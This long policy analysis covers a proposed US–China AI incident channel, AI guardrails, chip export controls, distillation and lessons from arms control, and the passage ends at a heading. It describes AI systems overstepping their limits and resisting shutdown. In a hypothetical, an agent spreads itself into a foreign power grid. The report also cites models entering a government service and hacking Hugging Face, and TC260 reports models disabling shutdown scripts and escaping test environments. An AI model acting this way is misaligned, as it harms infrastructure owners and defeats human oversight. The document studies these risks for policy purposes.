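The incident channel is still mostly an idea. On October 3, a week after both governments published their agreement to establish it, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described such a system as something the United States was going to propose. Officials and state media have also given several different descriptions of the incidents it would cover.

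| Date in 2026 | Source | Incidents covered |
|---|---|---|
| September 20 | Bessent, reported by Sedensky | AI incidents that could affect national security |
| September 25–26 | The two governments' summit texts | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents", with no minimum severity |
| October | Yuyuan Tantian | Cases such as a model escaping or getting out of control, with the exact list still to be negotiated |
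| November 10 | Bessent, reported by Newsroom America | Serious incidents involving a country's own models |

If a model wiped a foreign retailer's files, that would be a serious incident, but it might not affect national security. A faked video of a general announcing an attack could affect national security even if nobody knew which model made it.

The governments may also disagree about what is dangerous. Lonergan notes that China considers AI's risks to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. If an American model flooded Chinese websites with banned political material, Chinese officials might consider it a serious incident, while American officials might consider it free speech. It would be easier to start with incidents at power stations, hospitals and banks, because neither government wants a runaway program there.

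### How an alert might travel

Suppose an American software company uses an AI agent to find and repair faults in programs that control industrial machinery. Without being told to, the agent follows a supplier's maintenance connection into China and copies itself onto servers that balance supply and demand on a provincial power grid. This causes no blackout, but the copies keep changing settings that they mistake for faults.

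Parts of this have already happened. OpenAI said that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, EconoTimes reported. OpenAI's models also hacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer, according to Roytburg. Hugging Face's staff tried to defend themselves with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model.

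**Detection.** The company's engineers notice strange network traffic at 2 a.m. The grid's operators had seen the settings change an hour earlier but assumed it was a software update. Neither of the September texts requires a company to tell its government about an incident, so the engineers might spend the weekend quietly trying to recall the agent. Roytburg reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called at the UN Security Council in September for fast, shared incident reporting, but an embarrassed company may be reluctant to report its own accident.

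The Chinese might also notice a problem first. Bessent spoke of a country reporting incidents that involve its own models, which might not let China ask whether an unknown program was American. A useful channel would have to let each country ask such questions as well as report its own incidents.

**The decision to notify.** On Saturday morning, the company calls the US government. Neither government has said which office would take the call, who could approve a warning or how quickly that person would have to decide. Lawyers might worry about liability, and intelligence officers might not want to tell China about a weakness in its network that they could use. Without a deadline, each official's safest choice is to wait for more facts while the agent keeps changing settings. The governments could agree to send a first notice within, say, two hours of learning that an agent was loose in the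 other country's power grid, even if they knew little else.

The Chinese operators need to know which servers the agent has reached, what it is doing and how to stop it. The Americans also want their message to make clear that nobody ordered the intrusion. The two governments have published no standard form for such a message. Chan recommends starting with "selective sharing" of limited information instead of first negotiating detailed rules on disclosure. Companies want to protect their trade secrets, so this would make it easier for them to cooperate, but a message that left out how to stop the agent would be of little use.

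China has to know that the message came from the US government. A criminal could send a fake warning to trick the operators into shutting down healthy servers, and AI makes convincing forgeries easier to produce. Dedicated equipment and codes exchanged in advance would largely solve this problem, but the September texts do not specify any technology. A code also would not prove that the American account was honest. The operators could check whether the agent was on the listed servers, but not whether anyone had sent it there.

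A Chinese duty officer should confirm within minutes that the message has arrived, even if the investigation takes days. The governments have not announced how quickly they will reply, which languages they will use or whether anyone will staff the channel at night. The reply would also have to address who removes the agent. If the American company sent a shutdown command into the Chinese grid without permission, it would be breaking into the same network again, and Chinese security software might treat the command as a second attack.

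Once the operators have removed the copies, China will want to know what went wrong and who will pay for the damage. The United States will want an assurance that its warning will not be used against it. Neither government has publicly promised that a country or company that reports an accident will be safe from sanctions, lawsuits or public accusations.

International rules on air accidents offer a possible model. Investigations under these rules aim to prevent further accidents rather than assign blame, which encourages people to be frank. But Yuyuan Tantian also wants consequences for a side that fails to report. The governments could combine the two ideas by protecting prompt reports and penalizing concealment. Each would then need a way to find out when the other had learned of an incident, most obviously from company records.

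In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have not agreed on when to notify each other or how to respond. A technical accident could therefore look like an attack. In the grid case, that danger is greatest after the first strange settings appear and before the first American message, so a slow decision in Washington could do more harm than a slow connection.

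### The Washington–Moscow hotline

Slow communication was a serious problem during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The US government needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct line, which opened that August.

The original hotline was a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, so each side could translate carefully and think before answering. Operators tested the line every hour, often with passages from literature.

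During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft to help. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the aircraft were going, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war. A government would use an AI alert in much the same way, to explain an alarming event before the other side acted on a wrong guess.

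However, the hotline gave the two leaders a way to talk but came with no rule about when they had to. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union added such a rule, promising to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could lead to nuclear war. As Bessent described the AI channel, either country could send an alert, but that is not a commitment to send one.

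A later American arrangement with Russia was closer to the AI channel. In 2013, Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed to notify each other of cyber incidents through the centers their governments already used for nuclear notifications. The Obama administration used this link in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the US election. The warning got through but didn't settle the dispute, and Russia continued to deny any involvement.

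### The calls China would not take

The United States and China already have several hotlines, including one between their presidents, set up in 1998, and one between their defense ministries, set up in 2008. In 2015 they agreed on procedures for using the defense hotline in a crisis.

On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina after it had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and China's defense minister, Wei Fenghe. China refused, even though the equipment was available. Its defense ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

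American specialists on China attribute such refusals partly to a decision-making system in which a general cannot easily improvise in a live conversation with an American rival before the party's leaders have settled their position. Beijing also suspects that Washington uses hotlines to escape the consequences of its provocations. In June 2023, Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, said that the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from waters and airspace near China. On that view, a dependable hotline might encourage American crews to take more risks.

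A government can also cut off communication as punishment, as China did in August 2022 when it canceled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. A government that treats dialogue as a favor will be tempted to withdraw it during a crisis, when the other side most needs an answer.

These problems would affect some AI alerts more than others. A Chinese official who learns that an American agent is operating out of control in a power grid has a strong reason to read the message, since it may explain how to remove the agent. That official has much less reason to answer an American demand to explain a suspicious Chinese program. Written messages would help in both cases because nobody would have to improvise. Beijing could also authorize a technical office in advance to confirm receipt and exchange facts about the software, and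 leave questions of blame to political leaders.

### The military memorandum

China's list of results from the Washington summit also included a promise of a memorandum between the two armed forces on crisis communication and prevention. The idea was almost a year old. Within days of the Busan summit, Hegseth said he and China's defense minister, Dong Jun, had agreed to set up military channels for defusing problems.

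There is no public sign that the two armed forces have concluded the memorandum, and Xinhua did not report it among the results of the Shenzhen meeting.

The defense link already had crisis procedures when China refused Austin's call, so another document about opening lines of communication would add little. The memorandum would be more useful if it required each side to keep an officer on duty and acknowledge messages within a set time, even during a political dispute. It could also list incidents involving automated systems as a reason to call, since a channel under the Treasury or the Commerce Ministry would be too far removed from the forces involved in a clash at sea.

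The two lines would overlap if an AI agent disrupted a network that served both civilians and the armed forces. Civilian engineers might report an accident while military officers, unaware of the report, prepared to respond to what they took for an attack. To avoid this, each government's two offices would have to share every alert as soon as it arrived.

### The case for building the channel

Lonergan prefers to judge the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, by whether they make accidental escalation less likely. In the November 2026 article, she declines to call them arms control because they have no enforcement or verification. She does not expect them to restrain AI development in either country or to change the balance of AI power between the two.

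That is a fair standard, but the channel has achieved little by it so far, because the public texts describe nothing an official could use now. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, also rejects an arms-control approach for now, according to China Daily. He cites the two sides' different views of the risks and a lack of the data such negotiations need. He thinks standards, principles and guidelines are more realistic.

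A channel could also do harm. A government might use it to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, or send vague alerts to see how the other side's defenders react. Officials might worry less about containing their own systems if they thought a quick apology would be enough. Governments can already lie through their embassies, though, and a dedicated channel would at least leave a dated record of what each side said, which investigators could later compare with evidence from the affected computers.

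The channel would be useful even between governments that distrust each other. The grid operators in the hypothetical case can check a list of infected servers even if they doubt that the intrusion was an accident. If the list is correct, they can remove the agent sooner, and their leaders have less reason to retaliate while it is still spreading. China might ignore some messages, as it did in 2023, but without a channel American officials would first have to find out whom to call.

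The two governments could start the channel without giving up any weapons, chips or models. They could name a duty office in each capital, agree on a one-page form and limit the first alerts to AI agents found in power, hospital and banking systems. They could then send regular test messages, as the operators of the 1963 hotline did, to find out within days whether anyone was reading them.

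## Limits on civilian advanced AI, and the technology rivalry around them

To prevent the release of dangerous models, and not just send alerts after accidents, the United States and China would need guardrails on how companies test, protect and release advanced models, and perhaps on how they use AI to build new ones. Both countries already have some domestic rules of this kind.

### The rules at home

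The United States has no general federal law on the safety of advanced models. In June 2026, Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

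Most of the binding rules come from US states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws mostly let companies write their own safety standards and then require them to follow those standards.

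China regulates public AI services nationally. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Much of the assessment covers banned political content. The rules do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public.

For other dangers, China relies mainly on guidance. On September 14, 2026, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the third version of its AI safety framework, prepared under the guidance of China's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"). Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law professor, said the framework is not mandatory but regulators can use it to assess companies, in an interview that the overseas Chinese site 华侨网 republished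 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!").

### Five possible guardrails

The most obvious guardrail is testing before release. Testers try to get a model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and check whether it stops when told to. The developer then fixes the problems they find or withholds the model. The two governments could agree on a list of dangers that every developer must test for, without sharing the results with each other.

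Chinese officials worry about many of the same failures as American officials. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working. It also describes models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores.

Protecting a model's weights from theft is a separate problem. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and can try to strip out its safeguards. A promise by the two governments not to steal each other's weights would be about as hard to enforce as their 2015 cyber pledge. Each government could more easily promise to make its own companies guard their weights against criminals, because both would want to do that anyway.

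Nobody needs to steal a model if its developer publishes the weights. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards of such models, and that developers cannot fix every copy. A guardrail for these models would therefore have to apply before publication, for example by requiring developers to remove dangerous material from the training data. TC260 also criticizes closed models, because outsiders struggle to check how their safeguards work.

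The Chinese company Moonshot said it had taken material on cyberattacks out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The lower score was still far above the previous model's 33 percent.

Action against criminals and terrorists would be the easiest to agree on. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested to the UN Security Council in September that governments start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, Roytburg reported. The United States and China have already renounced biological weapons by treaty, so a new ban would add little unless it required developers to check that their models refuse to help make such weapons. The two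 governments could also agree to warn each other about criminal groups that misuse either country's models.

The last possibility is a limit on AI that improves itself. If a model does much of the research that produces its successor, and the successor does the research faster, people may lose track of what they are building. TC260 writes that AI is already showing signs of accelerating its own development, and that people could become unable to predict or control its speed and direction. A limit might require a person to approve each major training run that an AI system has designed. This would be the hardest guardrail to negotiate, because the research happens inside companies, long before there is a product to examine.

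| Guardrail | American rules | Chinese rules | In a joint text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Voluntary federal access; published safety frameworks under state law | Security assessment for public services that could influence opinion | No, though Bessent expected the dialogue to cover testing |
| Protection of weights | California makes large developers describe how they secure unreleased weights | Named as a risk in TC260's guidance | No |
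| Downloadable models | No general federal license or ban | Guidance from TC260 | No |
| Criminal or terrorist misuse | Ordinary criminal law | Ordinary criminal law | No, though Wang Yi described a pledge |
| Self-improving AI | No limit; California developers must report their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | No specific limit; TC260 warns of the danger | No |

The joint wording from September covers only an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and the incident channel. Any of the five could come up under "risks", but the two governments have not committed to any.

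### What Trump will accept

Trump's public statements on AI risk changed a good deal during the autumn. On September 14, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). The following week, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. On September 24, he posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence where it was, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" He seemed to mean that the Department of Justice could prosecute people who misused AI and that no further limits were necessary.

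By early November Trump had softened. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19, the day he and Xi discussed "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. But he also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

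His condition in November is more informative than the change of tone. It would exclude a guardrail that slowed American companies but not Chinese ones, and might allow one that slowed both equally. However, his opposition to "robust regulation" would rule out most limits strong enough to slow companies in either country.

The administration is willing to use government power over AI companies, as it did with Anthropic in June. It seems to object to permanent rules and foreign supervision, and to prefer case-by-case decisions that it can reverse within weeks. That makes an agreement with China harder, because Chinese negotiators would want to know which American rule they were being asked to match.

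Some American companies want to go further than their government. Amodei told the Security Council that no leader, company or nation could manage AI alone, and proposed that governments start with small agreements and then build systems to verify each other's commitments. According to Roytburg, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. Altman's statement weakens the claim that competition makes slowing down impossible, although a company that slows down by choice can speed up again.

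### What Xi wants

Xi set out China's position in July at the opening of the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai. In his speech, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. He also urged countries to encourage open source, the free sharing of software and models.

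Right after his remarks on human control, Xi said that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. This is China's usual complaint about American export controls. TC260's framework goes further and lists export controls among the safety risks of AI, on the grounds that certain countries use them to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. If American negotiators asked to discuss the framework's warnings about runaway models, they could therefore expect China to bring up chips as well.

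Pakistan made the point more bluntly at the Security Council in September, warning that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", Roytburg reported. China has not used those words in its published speeches and guidance on the subject, but its position is very close. Pakistan is also a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and hosts.

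Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). No major Western democracy joined. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the conference and called the organization a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

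WAICO's stated aims are to promote cooperation and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Neither of Xinhua's reports mentions any power to test models or inspect companies. Xi's promises at the launch were mostly about development: 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. For now, WAICO is better suited to building support for Chinese technology than to restraining AI models.

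China's own worries about advanced models seem to have grown in 2026. When Anthropic gave a limited group access to its model Mythos in the spring, Chinese officials at first regarded its hacking abilities as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that officials then began to fear American companies would build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed. In her view, this gives Beijing a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse and crisis communication.

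After the Beijing summit in May, China announced a bilateral AI dialogue without giving a date. The United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. Although China announced the dialogue, it dismissed an American industry proposal for a slowdown as fearmongering, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

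### Declarations without Washington or Beijing

Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a wider declaration on general AI, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on November 9, 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Both the countries and the companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents.

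The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so signing it would have committed Washington and Beijing to very little. They probably stayed out because they disliked the forum more than the promises, since one day later Bessent described much the same program of testing and alerts for the bilateral dialogue.

### Chips and the Shenzhen summit

The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips because AI developers need large amounts of compute, the chips and processing time used to train and run AI models. American law bars the sale of the best AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent them in other countries. A company in Shanghai could train a model on American chips in Malaysia without importing any.

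On November 16, the day Trump left for Asia, the administration moved to close this gap. The new rule requires suppliers to get a license for data centers anywhere in the world that serve companies headquartered in China above a threshold of 12 million units of aggregate TPP, a measure of computing power (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). That is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s, advanced chips made by the American company Nvidia that count for about 15,800 units each. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

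Exporters now also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials think traders there are more likely to pass chips on to China. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry had already complained that the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that the Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion".

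The Commerce Department's export-control office issued the rule, but the office's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent's department, which leads the AI Dialogue on shared AI risks, therefore also helped write the latest limit on China's access to AI chips. Chinese officials can hardly treat the talks and the rule as unrelated, but influence over chip policy also gives a negotiator something to trade.

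Trump has tried to balance restricting chip exports with maintaining relations with Beijing. Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of being slow to stop exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood both sides, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

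Both the United States and China restrict Chinese companies' access to American chips. In December 2025, Trump signaled that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, though not its best chips. The administration later cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, or about 750,000 in total. By July, an American official said very few had arrived, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them, Stan reported. Lee explains that China's AI companies want the computing power, while its security officials fear dependence on American suppliers.

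Xi nevertheless made looser chip controls one of his main requests in Washington in September, according to Roytburg. Beijing apparently wants to be free to buy better chips while it builds its own. Bessent said after Shenzhen that China was probably "many years behind" in building them, AsiaOne reported.

The new rule did not stop the leaders from meeting or discussing AI, and there is no public sign that it led China to withdraw from the dialogue. That is some evidence that the two governments can keep disputes over chips separate from talks on AI safety. But the talks so far have involved only small demands, and China would find it harder to accept a limit on its companies' models a few days after losing access to the chips used to train them.

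### The dispute over distillation

Chip controls are less effective if a company can learn from a rival's model instead of doing all the work itself. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. A company that opened 1,000 accounts and asked 1,000 questions a day from each would have 30 million examples after a month, without access to the stronger model's weights.

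On September 8, 2026, two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is a common technique and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In July talks with the Americans, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as standard practice.

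Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. According to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both accounts could be true, since a company that uses distillation still needs good engineers and plenty of compute.

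Distillation is a difficult subject for the talks because the two sides see different problems in it, one of safety and the other of commerce. American officials can argue that a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards, and Chinese officials can reply that the Americans want to protect their companies' profits. If the United States raised distillation as a model security issue, China would have good reason to suspect the rest of the agenda too.

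### Why downloadable models complicate a deal

Chinese companies release many of their strongest models for download. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot release, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which made it the world's largest downloadable model in August, according to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026). American and European companies also release downloadable models, but the leading American laboratories keep their best ones closed.

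China gains users and goodwill by offering free models, and many of the users are American. In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese models because the models are cheap and easy to customize. The chairs called this a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

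Downloadable models also limit what either government can achieve alone. If California makes an American company keep a dangerous ability out of its model, a criminal can download a Chinese model that has it. The criminal could look for an American or French model to get around a similar Chinese rule. This is a good argument for a joint rule, because only a rule that covers all the main suppliers would keep the ability out of reach.

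But a rule on publishing weights would burden China more, since its leading companies depend on open releases to win customers abroad. A limit on self-improving AI would fall more heavily on the American laboratories, which have the most advanced models and the most compute to run them. Either limit alone would look to the more affected country like a plan to hold it back, while a package of both would at least place some of the burden on each.

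### Whether rivalry rules out a deal

The pessimistic argument rests on the small American lead, which CSIS measures in months. According to CSIS, both governments want the best models in order to win the competition but fear what those models could do. Suppose the lead is six months and the two sides agree to spend two months testing every new model. The lead stays at six months if both comply but falls to four if only the Americans do. An American president who cannot check whether Chinese companies are testing would be taking a risk, and a Chinese leader who is already behind would have even less reason to wait.

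On military AI, Bessent replied that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He is largely right about the laboratories, because a rule about who orders an air campaign does not delay their next model. His answer does not apply to civilian guardrails. Testing takes time, and a limit on self-improvement would restrict a method that might extend the American lead that Bessent wants to keep.

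A more hopeful view is that some guardrails would require little sacrifice from either side. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society Policy Institute, argued in DigiChina that Mythos was a reason for guardrails, crisis channels and defensive cooperation, not just for more export controls. He suggested that Washington consider letting China use such models defensively, to repair weaknesses in its critical infrastructure. Both countries would gain from this if criminals were the main threat. But the same models could also find weaknesses in the American power grid, and American officials already accuse Chinese hackers of hiding in US infrastructure.

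Each government can also suspect the other of using talks to slow it down. Beijing might see a demand for lengthy safety tests as an attempt to delay Chinese releases while American companies move ahead in private. Washington might see China's calls for global rules as a way to restrain the stronger competitor until Chinese chips improve. The first reaction to Mythos in Beijing and Trump's talk of a "globalist scheme" show how readily both sides think this way.

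The suspicion is reasonable, but the United States does not need talks to slow China, because its chip controls already do that without Chinese consent. China has less direct influence over American laboratories, so it would gain more from talks that delayed them. This may help explain why Trump is warier of civilian limits than Xi is.

The two governments could make such tactics less rewarding by choosing limits that take effect in both countries on the same day and lapse if either side stops complying. They could start with something narrow, such as a shared list of tests for whether a model helps users make biological weapons. A developer could run the tests in a few weeks without revealing how its model works, and skipping them would save only that time, so it would have little reason to cheat. Breaking a limit on self-improving AI might bring a lasting lead, and neither government would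 agree to such a limit unless it could see what the other's laboratories were doing.

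## What earlier arms-control agreements show

The United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other no more than the United States and China do now, but they still limited some of their weapons. Their successes and failures suggest which AI promises might last. So does a little-remembered promise that the American and Chinese presidents made in 1998.

### The arithmetic of cheating

A government that weighs only costs and benefits will keep an agreement if

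p × L > G

where p is the chance that the other side detects cheating, L is the loss the cheat then suffers, and G is the gain from cheating.

Inspections can deter cheating even if they miss most violations. Suppose a secret weapon is worth 20 points to a government, but if the other side discovered it, its sanctions and arms buildup would do that government 100 points of harm. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, the expected loss is 10 points, so the government still gains by cheating. If they catch one in four, the expected loss rises to 25 points, which is more than the weapon is worth.

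Detection does little to deter cheating without a penalty, though. If the other side would only protest, and the cheat would lose 15 points as a result, a country still gains by cheating even when it is certain to be caught. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank skeptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the negotiations. If rivals expect this reluctance, better satellites won't deter them.

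No leader can measure these things exactly, but the formula shows that a promise nobody can check might survive when a government would gain nothing by breaking it.

### Counting missiles from space

In May 1972, Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the SALT I agreements. One of them froze the number of long-range missile launchers (underground silos and submarine tubes) for five years. The United States had 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union about 1,600.

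Each side counted the other's launchers by satellite, without inspectors. Both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide launchers from them. A joint commission dealt with complaints.

A 1964 attempt to freeze missile numbers had failed. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, credit better satellites for the later success. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point instead to changes in the rockets. In the early 1960s, Soviet military and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both kinds of site, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the military missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets had grown larger. Both explanations are plausible, since a satellite has to see an object clearly and the object has to be recognizable as a weapon, though only the first problem has a technical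 fix.

The United States and the Soviet Union largely kept to SALT I's launcher limits, even after the agreement expired in 1977. But the agreement did not limit warheads, and satellite images could not show how many each missile carried. Both sides fitted several warheads to a missile and added thousands during the 1970s. An AI agreement could go wrong in the same way if negotiators limited whatever was easiest to count.

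### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which also dates from 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Countries may keep dangerous germs for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines. The treaty has no inspections. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then expanded its weapons program, partly through Biopreparat, an organization that officially made medicines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the program. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992.

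The convention did badly on every part of the formula. A weapons laboratory looked much like a vaccine laboratory, so detection was unlikely. American accusations after Sverdlovsk did Moscow little harm. The gain from cheating seemed large because many Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating too.

In June 1998, US President Bill Clinton and Chinese President Jiang Zemin called for a "practical and effective compliance mechanism" for the treaty, according to USINFO's *Clinton, Jiang Strongly Support Biological Weapons Convention* (1998). Three years later, the George W. Bush administration rejected the draft from the international negotiations, arguing that the proposed inspections would not catch cheats and could expose American military and commercial secrets. Inspections of AI laboratories would raise the same two objections.

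### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them (1,846 Soviet and 846 American), and each country's inspectors had checked the other's work.

Satellites were not enough this time, because trucks could move the missiles at night. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. Coe and Vaynman recount that American officials then concluded they could not accept their own proposal because of what Soviet inspectors might learn in American factories, including about stealth technology.

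The two sides eventually agreed on a narrower solution in which each stationed inspectors outside one missile factory in the other country. The Soviet factory made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans devised a sensor that could tell the two apart without revealing the permitted missile's design. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals objected to inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country.

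In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and other domestic upheavals can also make arms control possible, because a government that used to expect deception may now take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. The INF Treaty seems to fit this pattern, since Gorbachev had come to power only two years earlier.

The inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. Withdrawing did little to punish Russia if it no longer wanted the treaty.

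### Limits that outlasted the inspections

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. On some of these visits, inspectors picked a missile and counted the warheads on it. The hosts could cover the warheads, so the inspectors learned the number without seeing the designs.

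Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation over American support for Ukraine and stopped sharing data, and the United States responded in kind. Both nevertheless said they would respect the main limits, according to the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia*. The State Department later judged that Russia had not exceeded them on a large scale, though it may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of 2024. *The Aftermath*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), explains that American officials reached that judgment without inspections.

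The limits survived partly because neither side had much reason to break them. FAS notes that both had planned their new missiles and submarines assuming the numbers would stay the same. Both could also still watch silos and submarine bases from space, but satellites could not check compliance with a limit on software.

New START expired on February 5, 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year, and Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Russia then said it would respect the limits as long as the United States did.

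The COVID-19 pandemic interrupted New START's inspections, and the war in Ukraine, rather than detected cheating, ended them. Disputes over Taiwan or tariffs could similarly disrupt or end an AI agreement.

### The promise not to aim missiles

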